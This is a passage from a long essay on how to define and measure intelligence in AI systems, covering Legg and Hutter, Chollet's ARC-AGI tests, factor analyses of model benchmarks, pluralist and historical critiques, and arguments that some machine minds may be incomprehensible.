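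Legg and Hutter don't think this counts against a definition. They compare it with randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no regularity that would let anyone compress it. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, so statisticians run tests for common ones. If passing those tests were the definition of randomness, someone could design a sequence with an obvious pattern that passed every test, and it would count as random. Legg and Hutter would rather keep the definition strict and keep improving the tests.

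One usable approximation is José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, which replaces Kolmogorov complexity with a related quantity that takes running time into account and that a computer can calculate. The questions look like those in an ordinary intelligence test. An easy one asks for the next letter after a, d, g, j, and the answer is m. A harder one gives a, a, z, c, y, e, x. It alternates between a, z, y, x, which goes backwards through the alphabet, and a, c, e, which goes forwards two letters at a time, so the next letter is g. Each question has one answer that is clearly simpler than its rivals, which also makes the choice of reference machine less important. Legg and Hutter find people's results on the test intuitively reasonable, but they object that it only asks people to spot patterns, whereas an agent in the world also has to act.

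### How fast a system learns

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, AI researcher François Chollet (2019) objects to measuring intelligence by performance, because developers can improve a system's performance without making it more intelligent, by building in knowledge or adding training data. OpenAI Five, for example, beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after playing the equivalent of 45,000 years of it with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, within days players who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably.

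For Chollet, intelligence is the efficiency with which a system turns what it starts with into new skills. An estimate has to allow for three things:

- Priors: the knowledge built into the system before it starts.
- Experience: the amount of practice it gets.
- Generalisation difficulty: how different the new problems are from those it has practised on.

If two pupils get the same exam mark, one after a year of private lessons and the other after one night with the textbook, the second is more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

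Legg and Hutter take the opposite view of a machine that answers everything from a gigantic table of stored responses. They call it intelligent if it succeeds in a huge range of environments, however it does so. They also see no reason to give an agent credit for using fewer resources. A rat that could learn and solve problems like a person wouldn't be more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller. Their measure does favor fast learning to some extent, since a slow learner misses rewards, but it doesn't subtract anything for knowledge the agent already had.

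Chollet's definition doesn't refer to humans, but he insists that any measure based on it must. His argument starts from the No Free Lunch theorem. If every possible problem counts equally, any two problem-solving methods do equally well on average, so one method can be better than another only for some range of problems. Legg and Hutter had already pointed out that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because it weights environments unequally. But the weights come from the reference machine, so choosing that machine is also a way of choosing a range of problems.

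Chollet also thinks human intelligence is much less general than people suppose. People are very good at finding a short route through a small set of points on a map, but they do worse than one of the simplest computer methods at finding the longest route. They can pack shapes together in two dimensions, but find it much harder in three and effectively can't do it in four. He compares this to physical fitness, since an athlete who is good at almost every sport would still die at once on Venus. He concludes that "an anthropocentric frame of reference is not only legitimate, it is necessary", because the tasks that matter to people are the only ones researchers can meaningfully approach at present.

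In the mathematician's dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. A retired judge who learns new things slowly may still give excellent advice, and most people would call her intelligent. Chollet can accept this example because he offers his definition as a guide for research, not as the only valid definition.

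### ARC-AGI-3 and its ten human testers

The ARC-AGI tests put Chollet's definition into practice. In ARC-AGI-3, the player sees a grid of coloured squares, has a few possible actions, and must discover both the rules and the goal. The designers try to give all players the same priors. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that they allow only knowledge that psychologists think people have from birth or soon after, such as the ideas that objects persist and that some pursue goals. They ban letters, numbers, pictures of keys and the convention that green means "go".

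The score depends on the number of actions. If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions and a system takes 20, the system scores the square of 10/20, or 25%. If it takes 100, it scores 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a game of five levels, a system that matches the baseline on the first three and then gets stuck scores 40%. The amount of computing a system does between moves does not affect its score.

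When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best AI model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) gives 12.58% for the top system in an early preview in July 2025, but the preview used a different set of games. ARC Prize's paper had said that AI needs extensive knowledge of a field to reason well in it. Astra's result makes that harder to maintain, because the games are meant to require almost no knowledge.

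The score doesn't show that Astra learns as efficiently as a person by Chollet's definition, because it counts actions during the test and leaves out any practice the model had in training. ARC Prize found evidence of such practice with its earlier tests, which used numbers to stand for colours. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly translated the numbers into colours without being given the code, so it had presumably seen many such puzzles before. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize keeps most of the games private and makes them unlike the public ones. This makes direct practice harder, but it can't show how much related practice a model has had.

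Researchers also disagree about which ability the games measure. ARC Prize says that seeing the grid isn't what holds models back, because Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game when given specially built tools and instructions. The subtitle of *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) states the opposite view: *Perception, Not Planning, Governs ARC-AGI-3*. The jump to 97.1% doesn't settle the disagreement, because the tools and instructions may have helped the model see the grid. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the broader concern that such a test may measure skill at one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

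ARC-AGI-3 uses human results both to choose its games and to set its baselines. Ten members of the public try each game, and ARC Prize considers using it only if at least two of them finish it. The baseline for each level is roughly the middle result among those who completed that level, so people who got stuck don't affect it. When ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two people finished each one, not that a typical person would score 100%, although six or more of the ten finished many of the games. The designers would have to reject a game that no person could solve, even if some animal or machine found it easy.

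That is reasonable given what ARC Prize wants to know. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it builds new tests as the remaining gap between humans and AI changes. These tests compare machines with humans on learning, which makes them harder to pass by memorising answers than tests of performance. But we can't use them to determine whether a dog is more intelligent than a robot.

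### Prediction all the way down

Two Google executives, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, go much further than Legg and Hutter in separating intelligence from people. In *AI Is Evolving — And Changing Our Understanding Of Intelligence*, they identify intelligence with prediction. In their view, an intelligent system uses the past to model what will happen next, including its own actions. When a person reaches for a cup of water, the nervous system continually predicts where the hand will be and corrects those predictions as the arm moves. They were surprised that training a model on a huge scale to predict the next word produced such general abilities, and they take this as evidence about what intelligence is.

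They find prediction throughout the living world. In their account, thirst is a prediction that the body will need water, which the species "learned" over many generations as animals that did not feel thirst died. They describe life as "that which predicts itself into continued existence". They think that brain regions, and even single neurons, learn to model their neighbours, and that a society is a larger intelligence made of people. They compare the belief that intelligence belongs mainly to humans to the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth.

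They argue that a thing's function matters more than how it works. Birds and planes both have wings, although the wings have little in common except what they do. They also describe an experiment in which Agüera y Arcas's team at Google filled a simulated world with random 64-byte strings, some of which happened to contain simple computer instructions. The team repeatedly joined two strings, ran the result as a program and separated them. After a few million rounds, strings appeared that copied themselves. The experiment is good evidence that self-copying programs can arise from randomness. Applying this result to intelligence requires the further assumption that whatever keeps itself going is predicting something, which the experiment doesn't test.

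The word "prediction" covers all these cases only if it is used very broadly. A cactus stores water before a drought, but no part of it needs to work out that a drought is coming. Natural selection favoured plants that stored water, and each new cactus inherits the trait. Calling this a prediction obscures the distinction in Chollet's definition between what a system has learned and what it started with. An animal that finds a new water hole after the old one dries up has adapted to a change in a way that the cactus can't.

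### Cells and thermostats

Legg and Hutter's measure gives even a thermostat some universal intelligence, a result that critics often hold against broad definitions. It also gives some to a program that does nothing, because some environments give out rewards whatever the agent does. But a scale can include everything as long as it separates the things that people need to tell apart, just as ice has a temperature although nobody calls it warm. Legg and Hutter's scale puts the thermostat near the bottom on any sensible reference machine.

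An ordinary thermostat has no intelligence under Chollet's definition, because it never acquires a skill. A bacterium that only carries out inherited responses would have none either. The prediction view includes every living cell but probably also excludes the thermostat, which reacts to the present temperature without modelling the future.

Chollet observes that markets, companies and biological evolution also fit common definitions of intelligence, since they adapt and can be said to achieve goals in many environments. He thinks people don't call them intelligent only because they aren't human-like enough. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika would presumably call that prejudice, but people may also be using the word in a narrower sense. When they call someone intelligent, they usually expect her to cope with unfamiliar problems and to understand if they explain what they want. A market can't understand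 an explanation, and a bacterium has very little ability to cope with unfamiliar problems.

A manager who wants to leave Astra alone for a month learns nothing useful from hearing that Astra and a bacterium both make predictions. Legg and Hutter's number would help her more if someone could estimate it for environments like her office, but that estimate would amount to a test of office work. A biologist studying how nervous systems grew out of simpler kinds of control might learn a lot by treating cells and brains as predictors. But she could learn just as much by calling what they share "prediction" and keeping the word "intelligence" for what a brain can do and a cell can't.

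## The case for many kinds of intelligence, or for dropping the word

Legg and Hutter's formula defines intelligence without reference to people but still gives every agent a single number. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept almost the same definition, adding that the agent must use information. They agree that intelligence becomes more general as the range of goals and environments widens, but they reject the single number because they don't think anyone can add up the results without making arbitrary choices.

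They argue against the linear model, the assumption that one could rank all intelligent beings, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. In the usual version, "narrow" AI such as a chess program is at the bottom, even if it beats every human at chess, because it can do nothing else. AGI comes next, at about the human level. Above it is superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected narrow systems to broaden until they could do what people do. Some writers also predict an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design better machines at an accelerating pace, and graphing that explosion requires a single scale of intelligence.

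Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that "human-level", the middle of this scale, is a shifting, vague and arguably unprincipled standard. It shifts because people raise it after each success, as they did after Deep Blue. It is vague because nobody knows how to weigh one set of strengths and weaknesses against another. It may be unprincipled because other animals presumably have general intelligence too. Apes are bad at spelling, but humans also lack some abilities, such as detecting electric fields in water or working out a hundred digits of pi in their heads.

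People who defend using humans as the standard for intelligence have practical reasons for choosing humans over apes. They can also keep the standard from shifting by fixing it in advance, but its vagueness is harder to deal with.

### How the weights decide the winner

Suppose system A scores 90 in mathematics, 90 in writing and 10 in remembering yesterday's work, while system B scores 60 in all three. If each task counts equally, A averages 63.3 and beats B's 60. If memory counts double, A's average falls to 50 and B wins. The two tie when memory counts 1.2 times as much as each other task, so even a small disagreement about its importance can change the result.

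An examiner can cause the same reversal without changing the weight of any existing test. She can split the memory test in two, perhaps into one part for facts and one for instructions, and give each part the same weight as mathematics. Memory then has twice the weight of mathematics, so deciding what counts as one task is also a way of choosing weights.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine someone listing every type of cognitive task, weighting them all, and adding a penalty for total failure at anything important. A system might then have an intelligence of 3.56 according to Model X. They argue that there would always be a Model Y that was about as plausible and gave a very different answer.

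Some rankings hold under any choice of weights. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten of Hendrycks and colleagues' domains, so no weighting of those domains could put GPT-4 ahead. Someone who rejects a single scale can still say that one system is better than another if it is at least as good at everything on the list and better at something. If each system is better at something, she can't rank them until she knows what the ranking is for.

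### Savants and strangers

Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who describes current chatbots as "savant" systems, meaning that they are better than people at one or more things and worse at others. Schneider points out that such a system would have to get worse at some tasks before it behaved like a normal human. She warns that people who expect a humanlike machine to arrive before superintelligence might be caught off guard.

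On a linear scale, a machine that went from below human intelligence to above it would have to equal it at some point. Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider but reject a comparison to climbing a mountain, where every hiker who reaches the summit passes the three-quarter mark, whatever path they take. They don't think intelligence has a well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also note that many autistic people object to the label "savant syndrome", which has been used to stereotype them. The pair's own terms are "familiar" and "strange" intelligence. An intelligence is familiar to the extent that it resembles ours. It can be outwardly familiar, by acting as we do, or inwardly familiar, by using the same mental processes. Turing's test checks only for outward familiarity. Familiarity also depends on who is judging, since a hunter-gatherer and a professor may each find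 the other's way of thinking strange. A dog is more familiar to most people than an octopus, but both have to find food and mates. AI systems don't, and they have goals imposed by their makers, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider AI the strangest intelligence people have met so far.

The claim that language models are strange is easier to believe about their internal workings than about their behavior. They learned from human writing, and a chatbot can discuss a divorce with someone, which a dog can't. But calling a system strange doesn't rank its intelligence above or below anyone's, so a single absurd mistake doesn't show that it lacks general intelligence.

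### Scores that rise together

Most of the evidence is against the claim that different intellectual skills are poorly correlated in humans, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel take from the psychologist Howard Gardner. In 1904 Charles Spearman proposed that a general intelligence, *g*, explained why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that a single dimension typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's test scores. Measures of *g* from independently designed sets of tests correlate at above 0.95, which is close to perfect. These measures also help predict people's education, health and performance at work.

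The single dimension is a weighted total of the test scores, with the weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between test-takers as possible. If it captured 100%, anyone who knew a person's total could work out their score on every test. If ten tests were unrelated, it would capture only about 10%.

Researchers have used the same kind of analysis on AI models, treating each model as a test-taker. Ilić and Gignac published a large study in 2024, and four more studies followed in 2026. Krakauer collected published scores in general knowledge, mathematics, science and coding. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) both used scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from many developers in the same way. *AGC-Bench* (2026) covers six areas of creativity, including storytelling.

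| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variation captured by one dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | about 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79.4% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 areas | 81.5% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The methods differ slightly, so small differences between the percentages mean little. But every figure is higher than the usual one for humans.

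A single number also predicts results it wasn't based on. For each of four tests meant to resemble paid work, Zhu hid the models' scores and predicted them from each model's average on the other eleven tests. The average accounted for 77% of the variation. Replacing it with three separate factors raised this to about 81%. This small gain is not entirely certain, because the extra factors helped with the prediction methods that fitted best but not with some others.

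Researchers disagree on how many factors there are. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes an earlier analysis of 29 models that found several factors, the largest of which accounted for only a third of the variation the tests shared. Zhu cites another analysis that found eight factors among 60 models, and points out that the number depends on both the data and the rule for counting factors.

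These results weaken the case against ranking today's commercial models on a single scale. A reversal like the one between A and B requires systems that are much better at some things than at others. If a model that is good at mathematics is usually good at everything else on the list, most sensible weightings will put the models in much the same order. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say a single scale loses a huge amount of information to the extent that abilities are weakly correlated. Abilities are strongly correlated on today's benchmarks, so the loss is much smaller than their argument suggests.

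### Why the pattern may not extend to other minds

Newer AI models tend to be better at everything, so their scores on different tests can rise together, just as reading, arithmetic and shoe size all increase with age among schoolchildren. When Krakauer removed the effect of release date, the share of variation captured by one dimension fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu's corresponding figure, a share of only the variation that the tests have in common, fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the change is so uncertain that it could be zero. Release date explains part of the pattern, but a strong common factor remains.

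Similar training may explain much of the rest. Companies train their models on overlapping internet text and try to improve their scores on well-known benchmarks. Krakauer found that one dimension captured 92% of the variation among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, when most companies were building bigger networks and training them on more data. It captured 77% among seven models from the next six months, when designs had begun to diverge. The figure for later models was 64% on a slightly different set of tests, but he had only four such models and says he can't confirm a second factor.

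Another of his findings is less persuasive. After subtracting the common dimension, he found that models with a high remaining score on one test tended to have low ones on others, with an average correlation of −0.24. He takes this as evidence that models gain some skills at the expense of others. But his five tests count almost equally towards the common dimension, so subtracting it is much like subtracting each model's own average. Each model's remaining scores must then be positive on some tests and negative on others. With five tests, this subtraction alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25.

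The tests may also be too similar. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats its single factor partly as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. Factor analysis also depends entirely on differences between test-takers, so an ability that every model lacks can't affect the result. If every model scored zero for storing new memories, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 did, the analysis would not show that anything was missing.

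Even a real common factor among chatbots wouldn't provide a scale for measuring other minds. Among cars, a more powerful engine usually goes with a higher top speed, but a tugboat can have a far more powerful engine than a family car and still be much slower, because it is built for a different job. Krakauer mentions evidence of a general factor in mice, but that factor describes how mice differ from one another and can't be used to rank a mouse against a chatbot.

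Researchers also disagree about whether the factor is a cause or only a summary. Spearman thought that *g* was a kind of mental energy, which would explain why the scores are correlated. Others think that different tests draw on overlapping skills, or that skills help one another to develop. In that case *g* is more like a price index, which rises when bread and petrol become more expensive but doesn't cause the increase. Ilić and Gignac were cautious about the factor they found in language models and preferred to call it achievement, not intelligence.

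### When every creature is intelligent in its own way

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) distinguishes two positions that researchers often hold without stating. Realists think intelligence is a single capacity that can exist in any system. Pluralists think there are many capacities, each tied to a particular kind of creature and its surroundings, and that no common standard can rank them.

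One of their examples is the desert ant, which finds its way home across featureless ground by tracking how far and in which direction it has gone. This method would work badly in a forest full of obstacles, where landmarks would be more useful. A realist says that ants and people solve the same problem, finding the best route, in different ways. A pluralist replies that only an outside observer sees a single problem, and that the ant and the person are doing different things.

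Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge a serious problem with pluralism. If intelligence is whatever mental strategy lets a creature succeed in its own surroundings, then almost every surviving species has it, and we learn nothing about an animal by calling it intelligent. They suggest that other properties would then be more useful, such as how dangerous a system is to others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel can avoid most of this problem, because on their definition a creature that succeeds in only one kind of place has a less general intelligence than one that succeeds in many. But anyone who accepts the pluralist conclusion has to ask what use the word "intelligence" still has.

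### Giving up the search for its nature

Arnold (2026), in *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, interviewed the philosopher Tim Crane, who thinks that intelligence has no hidden nature for scientists to discover. Crane compares "intelligent" to "moral" and "rational", words that people use to judge thoughts and actions. A person can think unintelligently, so intelligence isn't the capacity to think. People also call someone emotionally intelligent if she handles others well, even if she is hopeless at logic. For Crane, limiting the word to what IQ tests measure is just a decision about how to use it.

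He doesn't want to ban the word. According to CFUL's *Petrus Hispanus Lectures 2026* (2026), the outline of two lectures he prepared for the University of Lisbon's philosophy centre, researchers can sensibly judge a machine's performance as intelligent or not, but they can't investigate intelligence as such. He would have them ask instead which cognitive tasks computers can perform. He adds that the Turing paper often treated as a founding text of AI uses the word "intelligence" only twice.

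Crane believes that arguments about intelligence hide other arguments that people ought to be having. The old AGI clause in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI illustrates this, since a dispute about its definition of AGI would really have been about money.

Crane's reasoning has two gaps. "Healthy" is also a word of praise, yet doctors have learned a great deal about what keeps people healthy, so an evaluative word can still pick out something worth investigating. Crane also concludes that there can be no superintelligence without a scale of intelligence, but Bostrom's definition requires only that a system greatly outperform people in virtually every domain. If a machine did that, it would hardly matter how we weighted the domains, and we could tell it was ahead without a scale.

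In *What is intelligent life?*, the archaeologists Desmond and Haslam think that intelligence is a label for a jumble of separate traits that helped human ancestors survive, and that people apply it when someone solves a problem in a way they didn't expect. Some California ground squirrels chew shed rattlesnake skin and rub it on their fur to disguise their scent, which looks clever. A squirrel that freezes in front of a car looks stupid, although keeping still normally protects it from predators. Desmond and Haslam attribute the difference to the person watching. But surprise can't be the whole explanation, because a teacher still thinks a pupil is intelligent once she expects good answers from him.

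### A word for ranking people

In *The Problem with Intelligence*, Cave (2020) focuses more on what people have used the concept to justify. Aristotle argued that those with the most reason should rule and that those without it were natural slaves. European colonisers used similar claims to defend taking other people's land. Francis Galton, who invented the term "eugenics", wanted people he considered mentally inferior to have fewer children.

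Alfred Binet designed his 1905 test to find children who needed special education, not to rank everyone. American psychologists who supported eugenics soon used it for other purposes. They tested 1.75 million army recruits during the First World War, and in 1923 Carl Brigham used the results to rank races by intelligence. He later admitted that his analysis was baseless, but by then his work had contributed to racial segregation and much stricter immigration laws.

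Cave thinks this history still affects AI. He cites research showing that academic fields that prize "brilliance", including computer science, have fewer women and African Americans. He also suggests that the fear of superintelligence comes partly from the old idea that the cleverest are entitled to rule. That may help explain why some people find the prospect so frightening, but it can't show that they are wrong, because a machine could take control without being entitled to it.

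Cave doesn't reject the science of intelligence testing, and he says it would be "quixotic" to abandon the word "intelligence". He wants people who use it to remember that it carries a judgement of worth. The history he recounts gives them a practical reason to be careful with a single scale, since institutions have used such scales to decide who could enter a country or go to university.

### Whether "capability" does any better

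Many AI researchers already prefer to talk about capabilities, which sounds more modest, but changing the word achieves little on its own. Zhu describes a project that combined 38 benchmarks into one capability scale for 179 models. Whoever builds such a scale has to choose tests and weights, just as they would for an intelligence scale, and those choices can just as easily reverse the order of A and B.

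The new word wouldn't prevent the abuses that Cave describes either. "Intelligence" was not a common term in English until the late nineteenth century, and before then people justified the same hierarchies by talking about "mental ability" or the "faculty of reason". People could also rank nations by their "cognitive capabilities".

Naming a single skill avoids the problem of weights, but the name can still mislead. Oldenburg and colleagues point out that a pluralist may doubt whether a language model that gives correct sums is doing arithmetic in the sense that a person is. The label comes from human life and may lead people to expect the abilities that go with arithmetic in humans, such as noticing when an answer is absurdly large. Krakauer adds that a model with a calculator and a web browser isn't the same system as the model alone, so anyone describing what it can do has to state which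 tools it had.

A claim that specifies the task, the tools and the error rate avoids most of these objections. A hospital might learn that a system can turn a doctor's dictated notes into a referral letter without internet access, making fewer than one serious mistake per thousand letters. Nobody could use that result to rank people, apes or bacteria. But the hospital's staff will soon want to use the system for kinds of letters it hasn't been tested on, and they will have to guess which of its abilities tend to occur together.

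## The case that some machine minds will be beyond us

If the hospital's staff understood how the system works, they could better guess what it would do with an unfamiliar letter. Several philosophers and computer scientists think such understanding will never be possible with some machines.

A common picture of such a mind comes from *Solaris*, a 1961 novel by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem. Scientists study an ocean that seems to think. It throws up enormous structures and later produces visitors in human form. The structures are regular enough to classify, but nobody can say what they mean to the ocean. Pierucci and colleagues begin their paper with this ocean and suggest that it may think in distinctions that humans don't have. Lem's scientists can't tell whether its mind is untranslatable in this way or only opaque, meaning that they haven't worked it out yet.

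### Minds with limits built in

A rat can learn many mazes, but it would presumably never learn one where the way out is to turn right at every prime-numbered junction and left at all the others, because it can't form the concept of a prime number. Human brains evolved too, so there may be rules we can't find because they depend on concepts we can't form.

In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn uses the term "cognitive closure" for a mind's inability to grasp a property through any of its ways of forming concepts. Monkeys presumably can't grasp the property of being an electron, but electrons still exist. McGinn cites the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which they aren't.

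McGinn's own example of a mystery is how the brain produces consciousness. He is sure that some natural property of the brain explains it, but he thinks humans can't grasp that property. We can observe our experiences by looking inward, but not how they depend on the brain, and he doesn't believe that looking harder would give us the concept we lack.

He was writing about brains, but the reasoning extends to machines. If there are concepts that humans can't form, a machine that forms concepts differently might have some of them, and its thinking would then be untranslatable. This makes untranslatable machine minds possible, but it gives no reason to think that any particular machine has one.

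McGinn also describes what closure would be like from the inside. Suppose a mind could form concepts only of things it had perceived. It could never think of atoms, so it could never explain why ice melts. It could still notice the melting and would always be puzzled by it. A researcher who found an untranslatable pattern in a neural network might be in the same position. But people are also puzzled by problems that they later solve. The philosopher John Locke concluded in the seventeenth century that the true science of matter would always be beyond us, and McGinn admits that Locke now looks wrong.

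The usual objection is that humans, unlike rats, can extend their abilities. People can build detectors for ultraviolet light, which they can't see, and they can write down calculations too long to hold in their heads or share them with colleagues. McGinn could reply that instruments extend the senses, but closure is a limit on the concepts a mind can form, so a rat with a microscope would be no closer to understanding electrons.

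Notation is harder to dismiss, because it helps people reason about things they can't imagine. Hardly anyone can picture four-dimensional space, but anyone who knows Pythagoras's theorem can calculate distances in it by adding another squared term. Still, notation's success so far doesn't guarantee that it will work for every concept.

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, argue that McGinn confuses two senses of "understand": having a true theory of something, and finding that a theory makes intuitive sense. An astronomer may fully grasp Ptolemy's Earth-centred system although it is false, and people might discover a true theory that nobody ever finds intuitive. McGinn's evidence is mostly that philosophers are baffled by consciousness. Vlerick and Boudry reply that this could show at most that the true theory would never feel right to us,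 not that we couldn't find it.

Engineers might likewise have a true theory of a pattern in a machine's network without ever finding it intuitive, and the hospital's staff would probably be content with the theory.

### A proof that nobody can read

People can also fail to understand something just because there is too much of it. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, used a computer to settle a question for which the mathematician Ronald Graham had offered $100. The question was whether someone can colour each of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on red or blue so that no solution of a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, has all three numbers in the same colour. This is possible for the numbers from 1 to 7,824, but not for the numbers from 1 to 7,825.

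There are 2⁷⁸²⁵ ways to colour the numbers from 1 to 7,825 red or blue, far too many to check one at a time, so the program had to rule out huge groups of them at once. *The Science of Brute Force*, a later article on the same proof, illustrates the method with a smaller puzzle, colouring the numbers from 1 to 9 so that no three different numbers with a + b = c share a colour. Suppose 1 and 3 are both blue. Then 2 must be red, because 1 + 2 = 3, and 4 must be red, because 1 + 3 = 4. So 6 must be blue, because 2 + 4 = 6. Then 7 and 9 must be red, because 1 + 6 = 7 and 3 + 6 = 9. But 2 + 7 = 9, and all three are red. This argument rules out all 128 colourings in which 1 and 3 are blue, and five more cases like it rule out the rest.

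For the harder problem, the program split the colourings into a million cases and then split those into billions of smaller ones. The work took about two days on 800 processors, and the proof fills almost 200 terabytes. Someone reading day and night at 250 words a minute would need about 250,000 years to finish it, assuming six bytes a word. The University of Southern Denmark's announcement, *Finally, the 10 billion-year mathematical brain teaser has been solved*, gives a figure of 10 billion years for a reader who is also looking for errors.

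A program can check the proof without a person having to read it. Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp (2016), in *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking*, reconstructed the proof and ran it through a checking program that they had formally verified. The program confirmed all one million cases in 2,608 days of computing time, spread over many processors, using at most 67 megabytes of memory. The translation of the problem into logic could still contain a mistake, but the program Heule and colleagues used for it is only 19 lines long, so a person can check it by hand.

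Heule and colleagues say that from a human point of view such a proof is "a giant heap of random information". *The Science of Brute Force* uses the word "alien" for a short statement that can be proved only at enormous length. But the proof consists of small logical steps about which numbers are red and which are blue, and a patient schoolchild could learn to follow them. So although the proof is too long for a person to survey, it gives no reason to believe that anything is untranslatable.

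People have even drawn a partial explanation from the computation. Heule and colleagues found that in every successful colouring of the numbers up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 have one colour, while 625 and 7,800 have the other. Since 5,180² + 5,865² = 7,825² and 625² + 7,800² = 7,825², neither colour is available for 7,825. This argument is easy to follow, but nobody has a short explanation of why those four numbers are always coloured that way.

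A shorter proof may turn up. Heule and colleagues leave open whether a human-readable one exists. The Erdős discrepancy problem, which concerns patterns that no infinite sequence of +1s and −1s can avoid, is a precedent. A computer settled one case with a proof of about a gigabyte, and a mathematical proof of the general result followed. So an unreadable first proof doesn't show that people will never understand why a result is true.

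### Accurate or understandable

A decision by a large neural network can depend on billions of numbers, so a complete account may be as unreadable as the 200-terabyte proof. Yampolskiy (2019) argues in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* that, because of this complexity, some decisions by advanced AI cannot be explained in a way that is both completely accurate and comprehensible to people.

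He imagines a network that approves or rejects mortgage applications using a hundred facts about the applicant. A full explanation would list all hundred facts and all the network's weights, but that would be a copy of the network and would help nobody. An explanation that gave only the two most important facts would be easy to follow but inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed and might have changed the result.

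Yampolskiy supports this with a point about compression. There are eight strings of three binary digits, from 000 to 111, but only seven shorter strings, even counting the empty one, so no code can give every three-digit string its own shorter string. The same is true at every length. He treats a decision, along with the data and the network behind it, as one long string. A useful explanation has to be shorter than that string without losing anything relevant, and some strings can't be shortened without loss.

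But the strings that can't be shortened are those without any pattern, and a network that works well has patterns. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that a network can handle new cases only to the extent that it has picked up regularities from its training data, and those regularities make it compressible. They add that a compressed version needn't be easier to understand. A zip file, for example, is harder to read than the document inside it.

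Yampolskiy's conclusion also depends heavily on his demand that explanations be completely accurate. A doctor who says that an infection caused a patient's fever leaves out almost everything that happened in the patient's body, but she has still explained the fever. A bank could tell an applicant that the network would have approved him if he had earned £5,000 more and nothing else had changed. He could check that claim by running the network again with the higher income, and it would be true even though it doesn't mention the other 99 facts.

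People can't fully explain their own decisions by Yampolskiy's standard either. He accepts this, noting that most people can't say how they recognise a face, and concludes that the limit applies to every sufficiently complex intelligence. If so, the limit doesn't make machines any more alien to us than other people are.

Yampolskiy also makes the stronger claim that people aren't clever enough to understand some of the concepts a superintelligence would use. He compares the superintelligence to a parent who, when a five-year-old asks where babies come from, talks about a seed and an egg and leaves out DNA. He suggests that a concept requiring an IQ above 250 would be beyond everyone, since nobody has ever scored that high. But an IQ score only ranks people against one another, so it is unclear what it would mean for a concept to require a score that nobody has. The comparison with the child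 doesn't help much either, because she can learn about DNA when she is fifteen. Yampolskiy would have to show that adults can't also come to understand concepts that are beyond them now.

He quotes his earlier argument that a human mind has a limited number of possible states and so could never fully understand a mind with many more. But understanding a thing doesn't mean having a separate thought for each of its states. A child could understand how an odometer works even if it had enough digits to have more possible states than any human brain.

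Finally, Yampolskiy uses Kurt Gödel's theorem that some true statements about whole numbers have no proof. If decisions correspond to such statements and explanations to proofs, then some decisions have no explanation. He concedes that this correspondence needn't preserve what the decisions are about. It also leaves out the computation that produces a decision, which an unprovable statement lacks. Engineers can record every step of that computation, even if the record is too long to read.

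### More properties than descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues offer a more careful version of the idea that a network may contain more than people can describe. They use M for all the distinctions that a particular model represents and uses, and H for those that people can adequately relate to a human concept. They call anything in M but not in H a xeno-representation, from the Greek word for "foreign".

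One hypothetical example is a pattern of activations that appears in response to a deceptive promise, a chord sequence that doesn't end where listeners expect, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late step that changes the result of a computer program. A person might say all four involve a broken expectation, but the model might be grouping them by something more exact, for which that phrase is only a rough translation.

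Pierucci and colleagues use a counting argument to show that there is room for such things. At any point in its calculation, a network is in some state, which is a list of activations. They define a property of these states as any way of dividing them into those that have it and those that don't. "The model is representing Paris" is one property, and an arbitrary selection of states is another. To simplify, they assume that there are infinitely many possible states, which is a standard assumption in mathematics.

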